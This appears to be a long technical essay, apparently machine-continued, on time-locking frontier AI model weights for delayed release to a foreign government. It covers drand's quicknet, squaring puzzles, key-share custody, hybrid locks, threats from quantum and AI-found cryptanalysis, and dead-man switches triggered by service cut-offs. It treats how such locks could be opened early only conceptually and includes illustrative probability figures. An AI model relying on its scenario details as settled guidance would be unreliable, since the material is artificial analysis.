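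The League has already decided to close fastnet, the first of its main networks to support timelock encryption. Fastnet launched on 1 March 2023, and a few months later somebody found that they couldn't verify its signatures with a program written in another language. The cause was a label that the hash function mixes into its input. A new technical standard called for different labels for the two groups of points, but the League's software used the same one for both. This didn't threaten security, but it would have made fastnet awkward for other developers to use.

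The League considered running fastnet alongside a corrected replacement, which would have increased the load on its nodes by 90%. Its members voted instead to wind fastnet down and start quicknet, according to *`fastnet` is being sunset, long live `quicknet`* (Romailler, 2023). They would cut fastnet from 21 nodes to 14, lower the threshold from 11 to 8, and stop it in December 2023. Romailler warned that nobody would be able to decrypt files locked to later dates, because the members would delete their key shares. Users had to lock those files again on quicknet, but the League had no way to contact them, since anyone can use the public key without registering.

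In October 2023 the League expected the closure in early 2024, but a later notice on drand's blog gave users until 31 October 2024 to move. Even so, a 757-day lock made on fastnet's first day would have been due to open on 27 March 2025, almost five months after that deadline.

Someone who wants random numbers can switch to a new network in an afternoon, but the recipient of a locked file can't, because only a person who still has the key can lock it again. If quicknet announced its closure in 2028, the recipient would have to ask the supplier for a new lock, and a supplier that regretted the deal could ignore the request.

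### The record so far and the money behind it

The League has been very reliable day to day. Gailly and colleagues report that the main network had 100% uptime from August 2020, just after the relaunch. When a bug stopped a resharing that December, the old group kept running without interruption, according to drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020). Drand's status page showed 100% uptime over the 90 days to late February 2026. On 2 December 2026, the prize-draw site behind *Random winners anyone can check* was still scheduling draws with quicknet. By then quicknet had existed for more than three years, longer than the recipient has to wait.

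The record is good evidence that a short outage is unlikely to matter, but weaker evidence that the same key will still be in use in 2029, because fastnet closed for reasons other than poor reliability.

Much of drand's funding comes from Filecoin, a data-storage network that uses drand's random numbers to choose who adds the next block to its blockchain. In March 2026 Filecoin's funding programme granted $120,000 for running and maintaining drand (Rekhan and Daniels, 2026, *Filecoin ProPGF Batch 2 (General Track)*). In August Filecoin (2026) announced another $31,000 for resharing and for the servers that distribute the signatures. The project's milestones on Karma, a grant-tracking site, include a resharing, maintenance and on-call staff in each quarter of 2026.

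The August commitment runs through December 2026, the month the supplier hands over the file. Filecoin classes randomness as essential and will probably keep paying for it in some form, but Filecoin could move to a new network with a new key, as fastnet's users had to. The two governments could fund quicknet until 2029 themselves, since the sums are tiny compared with the value of a frontier model, or they could combine it with other locks.

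### A network run by the treaty parties

The governments could also set up a network of their own and write its rules into the treaty. It would use the same mathematics but could sign once a day, producing 757 signatures instead of 21.8 million. Each signature would show everyone that enough holders still had their shares.

Suppose there are nine holders. The supplier and an ally have one share each, the recipient and an ally have one each, and five neutral states hold the rest. The threshold determines how many neutral states each side has to win over:

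| Shares needed to sign | Neutral states the recipient needs for an early opening | Neutral states the supplier needs to block the release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 |

A supplier worried about theft would ask for a threshold of seven, and a recipient worried about betrayal would refuse. A threshold of five protects both equally. It is also the smallest majority, which matters because the security proof for this type of network covers only attackers who control fewer than half of the members.

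The treaty could forbid members to delete their shares before the last release date, which would address the problem that fastnet exposed. It would also need a procedure for states that join or leave. *Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for creating and resharing keys that allows one group to generate a key and a different group to hold it. Technical institutes could then create the secret under observation, and the nine states would receive the shares. In drand's setup procedure, one coordinator collects everybody's public keys, and the others trust it to do so honestly. Rival governments should not accept the list of keys without checking it themselves.

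The main disadvantage is that the nine states would know exactly which signature opened the model, and refusing to produce it would have no consequences for them outside the treaty. League members sign millions of rounds without knowing what depends on them, and stopping would inconvenience Filecoin and many others. Five states would have to refuse together to block the release, and the recipient would have to judge how likely that is. For a short wait, quicknet may well be safer. Over ten years, a treaty obligation to keep the shares looks more dependable than a series of annual grants.

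### Limiting decryption to a named recipient

quicknet publishes its signatures to the whole world, so anyone with a copy of the locked file could open it in the same second as the recipient. The second lock mentioned earlier, which only the recipient's private key opens, prevents this. The supplier encrypts the 32-byte key with the recipient's public key and then locks the result to round 56,372,212. Opening the file now takes both the signature and the recipient's private key. Gailly and colleagues call this designated-decryptor timelock encryption, and it requires no change to the network.

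This also makes collusion among the operators less dangerous. Eight corrupt organisations could still produce the signature early, but it would unlock only another encrypted key, which they could not decrypt without the recipient's help or its private key. The variant does not protect against the recipient itself, which could bribe the operators or pass the weights on after a proper release. It also adds the risk that the recipient loses its private key, and with it the model. Splitting the private key among several of the recipient's ministries would reduce that risk.

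Gailly and colleagues write that once the recipient has the locked file, "even the encryptor cannot prevent decryption" after the set time. If the supplier destroys its own copy of the key, has a change of government or goes bankrupt, the signature for round 56,372,212 will still open the file. The supplier could prevent the release only by stopping around half of the operators.

Gailly and colleagues also suggest using timelock encryption to pass on digital money. The owner locks a wallet's private key to a future date. If the transfer turns out to be unnecessary, the owner moves the funds elsewhere before that date, and the key then unlocks an empty wallet. A supplier of AI weights cannot cancel a release this way, because the encrypted weights are already on the recipient's disks.

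## Keeping the file closed until the date

A recipient that has the locked file on its own disks can copy it and attack the copies in secret, trying again whenever someone publishes a better method. In December 2026, the supplier therefore has to choose encryption that will hold until 1 January 2029, even against attacks that nobody has published yet.

### The cipher and the lock on its key

AES-256 encrypts the weights, and a public-key lock protects the AES key. A squaring puzzle holds only as long as nobody can factor *N*, and a lock to a quicknet round holds only as long as nobody can work out the group secret *s* from the network's public key.

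The cipher is by far the stronger layer, even against a quantum computer. The best known quantum attack on a cipher, Grover's algorithm, searches *k* possible keys in about √*k* steps, so it would need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key. Each step has to follow the one before, so at a million steps a second the search would take about 10^25 years. Splitting it among a million machines would make it only a thousand times faster.

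An attacker will therefore leave the terabyte alone and go after the short message that contains its key.

### How Shor's algorithm defeats both locks

In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that finds repeating patterns, and both public-key locks depend on such a pattern being hard to find. In the small puzzle with *N* = 253, the powers of 2 return to 1 after 110 steps and then repeat. For a 2,048-bit *N*, nobody has published a practical way to find this period on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can calculate the powers for a huge range of exponents at once. It can't read them all out, but it can make most of the possible readings cancel, as overlapping waves do. An ordinary computer can then work out the period from the number that remains.

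An attacker who knows the period, 110, can use the supplier's shortcut. The solver of the small puzzle squares ten times to get 2^1,024 mod 253. Dividing 1,024 by 110 leaves a remainder of 34, so the attacker needs only 2^34, or 2^32 × 2^2. Modulo 253, that is 81 × 4 = 324, and subtracting 253 leaves 71, the solver's answer. The attacker can also use the period to find the factors of 253. Half the period is 55, and 2^55 leaves a remainder of 208 when divided by 253. The numbers on either side of 208 are 207, a multiple of 23, and 209, a multiple of 11, and 23 and 11 are the factors.

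In a real puzzle, the attacker would run the quantum computer once and then finish 757 days of squaring in a fraction of a second. Adding squarings would not help, because they only enlarge the exponent, which the attacker then reduces.

On an elliptic curve, the pattern involves two numbers, *a* and *b*. The network's public key is *P* = *sG*, where *s* is the group secret, so *aG* + *bP* is the same point as (*a* + *bs*)*G*. Adding 1 to *b* and subtracting *s* from *a* leaves the point unchanged. If *s* is 7, for example, 7*G* + 0*P* and 0*G* + 1*P* are the same point. Shor's algorithm finds this shift, which reveals *s*.

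With *s*, the attacker can calculate the signature for round 56,372,212 on a laptop. A higher threshold would not prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to bribe any operators. Resharing would not prevent it either, because it is designed to keep the public key the same.

### One attack, every round

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper from Google's quantum computing group (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes attacks by how much time the attacker has. A thief who wants to intercept a Bitcoin payment has only minutes, while someone attacking an old wallet whose public key has been visible for years can use a much slower quantum computer. The paper also covers attacks on a system's fixed public parameters, where the attacker needs the quantum computer only once to create an exploit that works repeatedly on ordinary computers.

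quicknet's public key is a fixed parameter of this kind. The League published it in August 2023 and intends never to change it. A single successful attack would yield *s*, which opens every file locked to any round, past or future. The attacker could rent the quantum computer for the job, or buy *s* from somebody who had already done it. A squaring puzzle is less exposed in this respect. If the supplier makes a new *N* for each recipient, an attacker has to run the quantum computer again for each one.

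Babbush and colleagues estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could recover a secret from a public key on Bitcoin's curve in minutes. This estimate does not apply directly to quicknet, which uses a different curve, BLS12-381. The secrets are about the same size on both curves, but point coordinates are 381 bits long on quicknet's curve and 256 on Bitcoin's, so each step of the attack would take more computation. If the number of error-corrected qubits grew in proportion to coordinate length, it would rise from about 1,200 to about 1,800. The running time hardly matters here, because an attack that took a month, though useless against a Bitcoin payment, could still open the locked file almost two years early.

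### How far away such a machine is

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit, which is why the estimates run to hundreds of thousands of physical qubits. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) assumes a square grid of qubits with an error rate of 0.1% per operation, as he and a co-author did in 2019, but his estimate of the number of qubits needed is now 20 times lower.

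| Target | Size of machine | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048-bit *N*, estimate from 2019 | 20 million physical qubits | 8 hours |
| 2,048-bit *N*, estimate from 2025 | Under 1 million physical qubits | Under a week |
| Bitcoin's curve, estimate from 2026 | Under 500,000 physical qubits | Minutes |
| AES-256 | 6,681 logical qubits | About 2^128 steps in sequence |

Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), who also compiled the AES figure, report in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* that existing machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits. Going from 3,000 qubits to 500,000 takes a little over seven doublings. Reaching that number by January 2029 would require engineers to double the number of qubits about every three and a half months without making the machines less reliable, which looks unlikely. But if better algorithms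 cut the requirement by another factor of 20, to 25,000 qubits, about three doublings would be enough, or one every eight months.

The requirement is still falling. Żarski and colleagues describe an open contest to improve the main step of the attack on Bitcoin's curve. By late July 2026, the best entry scored more than 50% below the reference design on a measure that multiplies qubits by operations, although resources are counted differently for the two designs. Google's group withheld its circuits and published only a mathematical proof that they exist. The group argued that researchers should now stop publishing the details of better quantum attacks. A supplier that follows the public literature may therefore learn about the next improvement late.

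The risk from quantum computers seems small for a lock that has to last 757 days, but it would be much larger for a ten-year lock.

### Attacks found in 2026

Attacks that run on ordinary computers could arrive sooner, and AI systems have started to help find them. In September, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). He then used the adapted software to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number, 16 days after the factoring of RSA-260 (Ivezic, 2026; Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A 2,048-bit number would need about 35 billion times as much work, or roughly a trillion GPU-years, by the usual formula for the method's running time.

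In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make 1,024-bit RSA easier to attack, one by forging signatures and the other by factoring keys. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports a saving of a factor of 3.5, and its title mentions four billion queries for a single forgery. A time-lock puzzle has no signing device to query, so only the factoring attack is relevant to it. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

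On 25 November, Google published a proof by another AI system, Cogentic, that a deterministic algorithm can factor any whole number within a time bound that researchers had reached only by relying on unproven assumptions. The previous best proven bound had stood since 1992, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026). Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the wallet maker Ledger, pointed out that the result gives attackers no faster method and is no reason to change recommended key lengths, BigGo Finance (2026) reports.

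Other results concern lattices, the basis of most post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, had survived two rounds of evaluation by the US standards institute NIST. Its designers withdrew it on 29 July, after a published attack roughly halved an important measure of how hard it is to recover the scheme's secret key. HAWK was only a candidate, and the attack did not affect the finished standards, but it shows how quickly a respected design can fail.

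On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices by a research version of Claude. One proves that a quantum computer can solve certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the lattices get larger. These problems are related to the two main NIST standards, ML-KEM for sending secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The other three papers support the security of lattice systems, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

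A new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, examined the results before publication. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh, who co-invented the kind of encryption that quicknet's locks use and co-wrote Google's quantum paper. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel estimates that attacking even the weakest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. The speed-up also applies only as one dimension of the lattice grows, whereas ML-KEM keeps that dimension at 256 and gets its stronger versions by adding components. Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers or against unstructured lattices. The panel nevertheless expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards.

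None of these published results opens either of the supplier's locks.

### The undisclosed findings

On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

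Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are also unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are not publishing their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Constantin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

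Outsiders disagree about which systems are affected. The NSA told operators to look for methods it has not approved, including most 256-bit elliptic curves and pairing-based cryptography, but it did not list RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken, or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He takes the mention of pairings as a further hint, because most pairing systems use groups of about that size. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required larger curves and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so its new list might have looked the same without any discovery. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted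 in Tsai, 2026).

quicknet is a pairing-based system with a 255-bit group, so it is on the NSA's list and matches Valsorda's description. The League's developers had only quantum computers in mind when they expected the design to last at least five years, so their estimate does not cover an attack on ordinary computers.

This supplier also has less reason than the public to be reassured by the official statement. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" could describe a barely practical attack that few organisations can afford. A government that wants a frontier model two years early may well be able to afford it.

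In the running example, the supplier hands over the file on 6 December, one day after the joint statement. An early opening cannot be undone, and the companies that know the details are hurrying to leave the older systems. Until those details are public, it would be reckless to rely on quicknet alone for a dangerous model, even though Hurst may be right that the curves are sound.

### How long the secrecy has to last

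The usual planning rule for sensitive data is that the time needed to move to better encryption, plus the time the data must then stay secret, has to be shorter than the time until someone can break the current encryption. A company that needs two years to upgrade and must then keep its records secret for ten should start upgrading at least 12 years before it expects a practical attack.

The supplier cannot withdraw an encrypted file it has already sent, so the original encryption has to hold for the whole period. Babbush and colleagues describe a similar problem with up to 2.3 million bitcoins in dormant wallets. Active users can move their coins to safer addresses, but coins whose owners have died or lost their keys cannot be moved, which makes them a "fixed target" for the first person with a large enough quantum computer.

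Government deadlines do not solve this problem. A US executive order of June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest, but these apply to systems that someone still operates and can replace. A file locked today until 2036 would spend its last years protected by encryption that others had abandoned as unsafe.

The date of a break also matters. A break in December 2028 would probably do little harm, because the recipient would get the model only a few weeks early, but a break in early 2027 would release it almost two years early. If the supplier has kept a right to cancel, or if the release depends on an event that may never happen, the file has to stay secret until the model is too outdated to be dangerous.

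The two layers allow a partial remedy. The supplier can deliver the terabyte now, because AES-256 protects it well enough, and leave the wrapped key with a custodian until the undisclosed findings are public. If quicknet turns out to be weak, the custodian can destroy that wrapped key and replace it. The handover would be quick, since a diplomat could carry the wrapped key on a memory card. Until the handover, the recipient depends on the custodian, which is a real drawback if the recipient has already begun closing its AI programme.

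### Larger keys, shared custody and mixed schemes

The simplest way to strengthen a puzzle is to use a larger *N*. Going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits makes factoring far harder for ordinary computers, and the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. It helps little against quantum computers, because the number of logical qubits an attacker needs rises only from about 1,400 to about 2,040. Each squaring also takes longer, so the supplier has to recalculate how many will fill 757 days. A lock to quicknet can't be strengthened this way because the network has already fixed its curve.

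Shor's algorithm does not work on a puzzle made from chains of hashes, since a good hash function has no repeating pattern to find.

A network could in principle keep quicknet's design and replace the curves with lattices. Cryptographers have known how to build the necessary kind of encryption from lattices since 2008, but dividing the secret among many operators is harder with lattices than with curves. Existing quicknet locks would still rely on curves.

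The supplier can avoid public-key mathematics almost entirely by splitting the file's key among trusted holders. It divides the 32-byte key into nine shares on the isolated machine used for the joint inspection, and any five shares rebuild the key. Nine institutions each receive one share and publish it on 1 January 2029. Four shares are useless even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. Couriers can carry the shares. If the supplier sends them electronically, it should use ML-KEM at its highest security level, because anyone who recorded the messages could try to decrypt them later. The machine can also record a hash of each share, so that no holder can pass off a false one in 2029.

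Under this arrangement, the risk lies with people rather than mathematics. Like the states in a treaty network, the nine holders would know what their shares open, and any five could open the file early or block its release. A share left in a vault for two years is also easy to lose without anyone noticing.

The third approach is to mix schemes with different foundations, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends. Web browsers already do this. Martin reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network uses ML-KEM, and that most of it combines ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. The supplier can do the same by picking a random string, locking it to the quicknet round, and giving the nine holders shares of the XOR of that string and the file's key. An attacker who breaks the curve then gets only the random string.

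Mixing old and new encryption methods is safer than replacing the old ones, because new methods can fail too. Żarski and colleagues list SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that researchers broke with an ordinary computer in 2022. The panel also advises building systems in which engineers can quickly swap one scheme for another. That is impossible for a file that has already been delivered, so a supplier has more reason than a website operator to mix schemes at the start.

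### Combining several locks

Requiring two locks makes an early opening less likely and a failed release more likely. Suppose each lock independently has a 5% chance of opening early and a 5% chance of never opening. If the file needs both locks, it opens early only if both open early, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the release fails if either lock never opens, which has a chance of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. If either lock is enough, the chance of an early opening is 9.75% and the chance of a failed release is 0.25%.

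With three locks, the supplier can require any two. It splits the key into three shares, any two of which rebuild it, and puts a different lock on each. The chance that at least two of the three locks open early is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%,

and the chance that at least two fail is the same.

| Arrangement | Early opening | Failed release |
|---|---|---|
| One lock | 5% | 5% |
| Two locks, both required | 0.25% | 9.75% |
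| Two locks, either sufficient | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Three locks, any two required | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Five locks, any three required | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring two locks out of three reduces both risks to about a seventh of what they are with one lock, so the supplier and the recipient have less to argue about. The extra locks take up at most a few kilobytes.

The 5% figures are only illustrative, and the locks' risks are often not independent. Shor's algorithm would break both quicknet and a squaring puzzle. Suppose the three locks are quicknet, a squaring puzzle and the nine holders, and a single breakthrough has a 3% chance of opening the first two together. Even if each lock's total chance of opening early is still 5%, the chance of the combination opening early rises from 0.7% to about 3.2%. Replacing the squaring puzzle with a chain of hashes removes most of that shared risk. The locks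 should also depend on different institutions, because a war or sanctions order that stopped several League operators might also stop some of the nine holders.

The combination of quicknet, the nine holders and a chain of hashes still works fairly well if one lock is weak. If the undisclosed findings mean that quicknet has a 50% chance of opening early, and the other two locks stay at 5%, the whole arrangement has a 5% chance of opening early. If quicknet is certain to break, that chance rises to 9.75%, because the file would then open early if either of the other locks failed.

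In a combination, a puzzle long enough to resist fast chips will usually open years late, so on 1 January 2029 the recipient would need both quicknet and the nine holders, and would have a 9.75% chance of not getting the model that day. In most of those cases the puzzle would eventually supply the missing share, so the model would arrive late rather than never. The supplier also has to hand over the puzzle at the start, outside the other locks, because the recipient could not begin the computation until 2029 if the puzzle were inside the quicknet lock.

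## Releasing the key when service stops

If the supplier ends service long before 1 January 2029, a dead-man switch could open the file within a few weeks. The name comes from heavy machinery that stops when its operator lets go of a button or switch, as Machart explains in *Sarcophagus* (2022). A dead-man switch for the file has to be much harder to set off by accident than one on a machine, which can be restarted, because a mistaken release is permanent.

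### Why silence cannot decrypt a file

The simplest design, a file that unlocks itself once the supplier's signals stop arriving, can't work because the recipient could open the file on the day of delivery by copying it to a computer with no network connection. That computer would receive no signals, just as if service had ended. Putting the key in a tamper-proof chip that monitors the signals doesn't help, because the recipient could unplug the chip and leave it in a shielded room.

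A time lock opens at a set time whether or not service has stopped. If the supplier locks the key to a quicknet round 30 days away, the file can be opened in 30 days even if service is excellent, and sending a later lock every month would not cancel the earlier one.

So someone the recipient doesn't control has to withhold part of the key during service and find out when service ends.

### A rolling wait

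The nine institutions from the earlier shared-custody arrangement could do this job, with a group of independent monitors to test the service:

1. At the joint inspection, the isolated machine locks the file's key with the recipient's public key and splits the result into nine shares, five of which are enough. The recipient takes the locked file home, and each holder takes one share.
2. Every day the monitors test the service from inside the recipient's country. If it works, they sign a proof of service containing the date and the latest value from quicknet. Nobody can predict that value, so nobody can prepare a stack of proofs in advance.
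3. Each holder checks the signature and moves its deadline to 30 days after the date on the proof.
4. After seven days without a valid proof, the holders warn both governments, which then have 23 days to fix the problem.
5. If the deadline passes, each holder's software sends its share to the recipient without waiting for anyone's approval.

Suppose the last valid proof is dated 1 March 2027. The holders send their warning on 8 March and their shares on 31 March, and the recipient can open the file that day.

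A holder that loses its own internet connection stops receiving proofs even if the service is still running. It should therefore pause its count whenever quicknet's values also stop arriving. The Soviet Perimeter system used a similar check, testing its links to the General Staff before treating the staff as dead.

Some of the nine institutions may close or withdraw before 2029. In *Dead Man's Switch Cryptography*, Banerjee, Bozhko and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first formal study of dead man's switches, using committees whose members change over time. The owner of the secret can choose release mode, in which the committee gives the secret only to people the owner has named, or delete mode, in which the committee destroys it. The paper proves both designs secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. Deletion could suit a supplier that wants to insure the recipient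 against a cut-off but never otherwise give up the weights. If service lasted until the end of 2028, the members would erase their shares instead of releasing them. A proof of deletion still has to assume that enough members erase what they hold.

### Dead-man switches already in use

The most familiar dead-man switch is probably Google's Inactive Account Manager, which shares a person's data with chosen contacts after a long absence. The user can set the wait at 3, 6, 12 or 18 months, and Google sends a warning by phone and email a month before it ends (Google, 2021). Google checks for several signs of activity, including sign-ins, Gmail use and check-ins from Android phones. Contacts must verify their phone number before they can download anything, according to Google's support page.

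Sarcophagus, a blockchain service, relies on operators called archaeologists rather than on one company. The owner encrypts a file with the recipient's public key, then adds an outer layer of encryption that the archaeologists can remove. The owner sets an opening date and keeps postponing it by signing messages. If the messages stop, the archaeologists remove the outer layer and the recipient removes the inner one. Archaeologists put up a bond, which they can lose if they decrypt early or late.

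The bond has to be worth more than a bribe, which may be feasible for a family's documents but not for a frontier model. Machart, writing for one of Sarcophagus's investors, reported that the project had raised only $5.47 million.

With killcord, a program called the publisher holds the whole key and posts it on the Ethereum blockchain if the owner fails to check in for 48 hours. The instructions warn that the key will be released even if the owner just forgets to check in or lets the account that pays for check-ins run out of money. They also advise users to assume that any file they upload will one day be readable, and not to use the tool if they couldn't accept that.

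| System | Who can open the data | What restarts the wait | Usual wait | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive Account Manager | Google | Ordinary use of the account | 3 to 18 months | Running in May 2026 |
| Sarcophagus | Archaeologists and the recipient together | A signed message from the owner | Chosen by the owner | Listed as operating in 2026 |
| killcord | The hidden publisher | A check-in from the owner | 48 hours | Archived, last changed in October 2023 |

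Digital Death Directory's *Google* gives the status of Google's tool, and Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-ipfs* gives killcord's. The evidence for Sarcophagus is Alchemy's *Sarcophagus*, a directory entry that doesn't state how many people use the service.

*Digging Fees Update Spec*, a design note from Sarcophagus's developers, sets a latest opening date beyond which the owner cannot renew, because otherwise an operator might never be able to leave. As that date approaches, the owner can let the file open or "bury" it. An access guarantee needs a similar final date so that the nine institutions know how long they are committed.

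A switch that sits idle for years may stop working without anyone noticing. Hackaday (2026) jokes about a ghost whose last messages never went out because a software update had broken a home-made script. The holders should rehearse the release every few months with a dummy file, letting the proofs stop and checking that five shares arrive.

All three systems detect when the secret's owner goes silent. In an access guarantee, the supplier owns the secret but the recipient is harmed if service stops, so the signal has to show that the recipient still has service.

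### Whose access, and to which model

A first definition might be that the recipient is cut off when its users cannot reach the supplier's AI service for 30 days. Recent cases show that this definition leaves much unspecified, although some of them concern email and office software rather than AI.

Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him in February 2025, and he moved to a Swiss provider, according to press reports summarised in *Life under sanctions*. Accounts differ on who decided to disconnect him, but Microsoft acknowledges "the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and says it never suspended services to the court. A daily test of the court's email would therefore have passed throughout.

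In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Microsoft's Hugh Milward told British MPs that the court, like Parliament, can turn its own users' access on and off. If a recipient's own administrators disconnect a minister because they fear sanctions, the supplier's records will show no cut-off. The agreement should therefore list the ministries, hospitals and other users it covers, and set how many of them must lose access before the key is released.

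In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other unsupported regions. The rule also covers access through cloud services, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says companies from these regions had been getting access through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. A monitor testing with a Swiss university's account would not have detected the cutoff. Monitors therefore need to test with the recipient's own accounts, including those of its companies abroad if the agreement covers them.

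The closest case to what the recipient fears began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been out for three days. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) says this was, by several accounts, the first export control on particular AI models. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, and the company could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its other models kept working.

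About two weeks later, the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July.

Whether a foreign government was cut off during those weeks depends on the wording of its agreement. It had lost the best model but still had AI service. If the agreement promised the same treatment as American customers, the breach began only when some of those customers got Mythos back.

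The US government gave the order because it believed somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which is a problem for any release triggered by a cut-off. A switch that responded by releasing that model's weights would have given the recipient a copy it could run without the supplier's safeguards, when the government was most worried about them. The danger is smaller if the locked file contains an older model.

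### Who caused it, and for how long

Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy shows that the pressure to cut off a customer can come from a government other than the supplier's or the customer's. Nayara is an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. After the European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, Microsoft, an American company, suspended its services to the refiner. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required this, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). A release trigger that covered only orders from the supplier's own government would have missed this case.

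*Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2025) reports that Nayara's lawyers told a court in Delhi that its staff had lost access to company data as well as email. An AI recipient could face the same problem even after a model is released, because the released model replaces the supplier's model but not any documents or customised versions stored on the supplier's computers. The recipient should therefore keep its own copies of these.

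Microsoft restored Nayara's service on 30 July, shortly before a court hearing. The suspension had lasted either two or eight days. Rediff dates it to 28 July, but Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites Reuters sources who put it on Tuesday, 22 July.

A provider may also stop service because of the customer's own conduct. In 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in the Guardian, as Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. An agreement can say that cut-offs for misuse do not release the key, but monitors who test only whether the service works cannot tell why it stopped.

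Large accidental outages have been much shorter. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, disrupted thousands of sites and apps, and full recovery took about 15 hours. On 18 November a faulty configuration file at Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Most traffic recovered in about three hours and the rest in under six.

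| Case | Time without service | 3-day rule | 14-day rule | 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Under 6 hours | Stays locked | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Amazon, October 2025 | About 15 hours | Stays locked | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Nayara, July 2025 | 2 or 8 days | Depends on the account | Stays locked | Stays locked |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Over 18 days | Opens | Opens | Stays locked |
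| Chinese-owned firms, from September 2025 | No set end | Opens | Opens | Opens |

Even a three-day wait would have prevented a release during either outage. A longer wait is useful because some disputes end in a settlement. Under a 14-day rule, the holders would have released a Fable 5 key on 26 June, five days before access returned. Thirty days seems a better starting point for a powerful model, provided the recipient can manage without it for a month. Milward mentioned Microsoft's Azure Local, which can run some workloads offline for a time. A smaller AI model on the recipient's own machines could similarly fill the gap.

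### How often a switch would fire by mistake

Suppose the monitors test the service once a day, and each test has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting a failure. The chance of no false alarms in the 757 tests before 2029 is 0.999^757, or about 47%. A switch that released the key after a single failed test would therefore have about a 53% chance of releasing it by mistake in that time.

Requiring three failures in a row appears to solve the problem. If the failures are independent, the chance that three given tests all fail wrongly is 0.001³, or one in a billion. A run of three could start on any of 755 days, so the chance of a false release is less than one in a million.

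But failures tend to come in runs, since a cable that is broken today will probably still be broken tomorrow. Suppose a monitoring fault has a 0.1% chance of starting each day and a 50% chance of lasting into each following day. A quarter of faults then last at least three days, and the chance of a false release before 2029 is about 17%, over 200,000 times higher than if failures on different days were independent.

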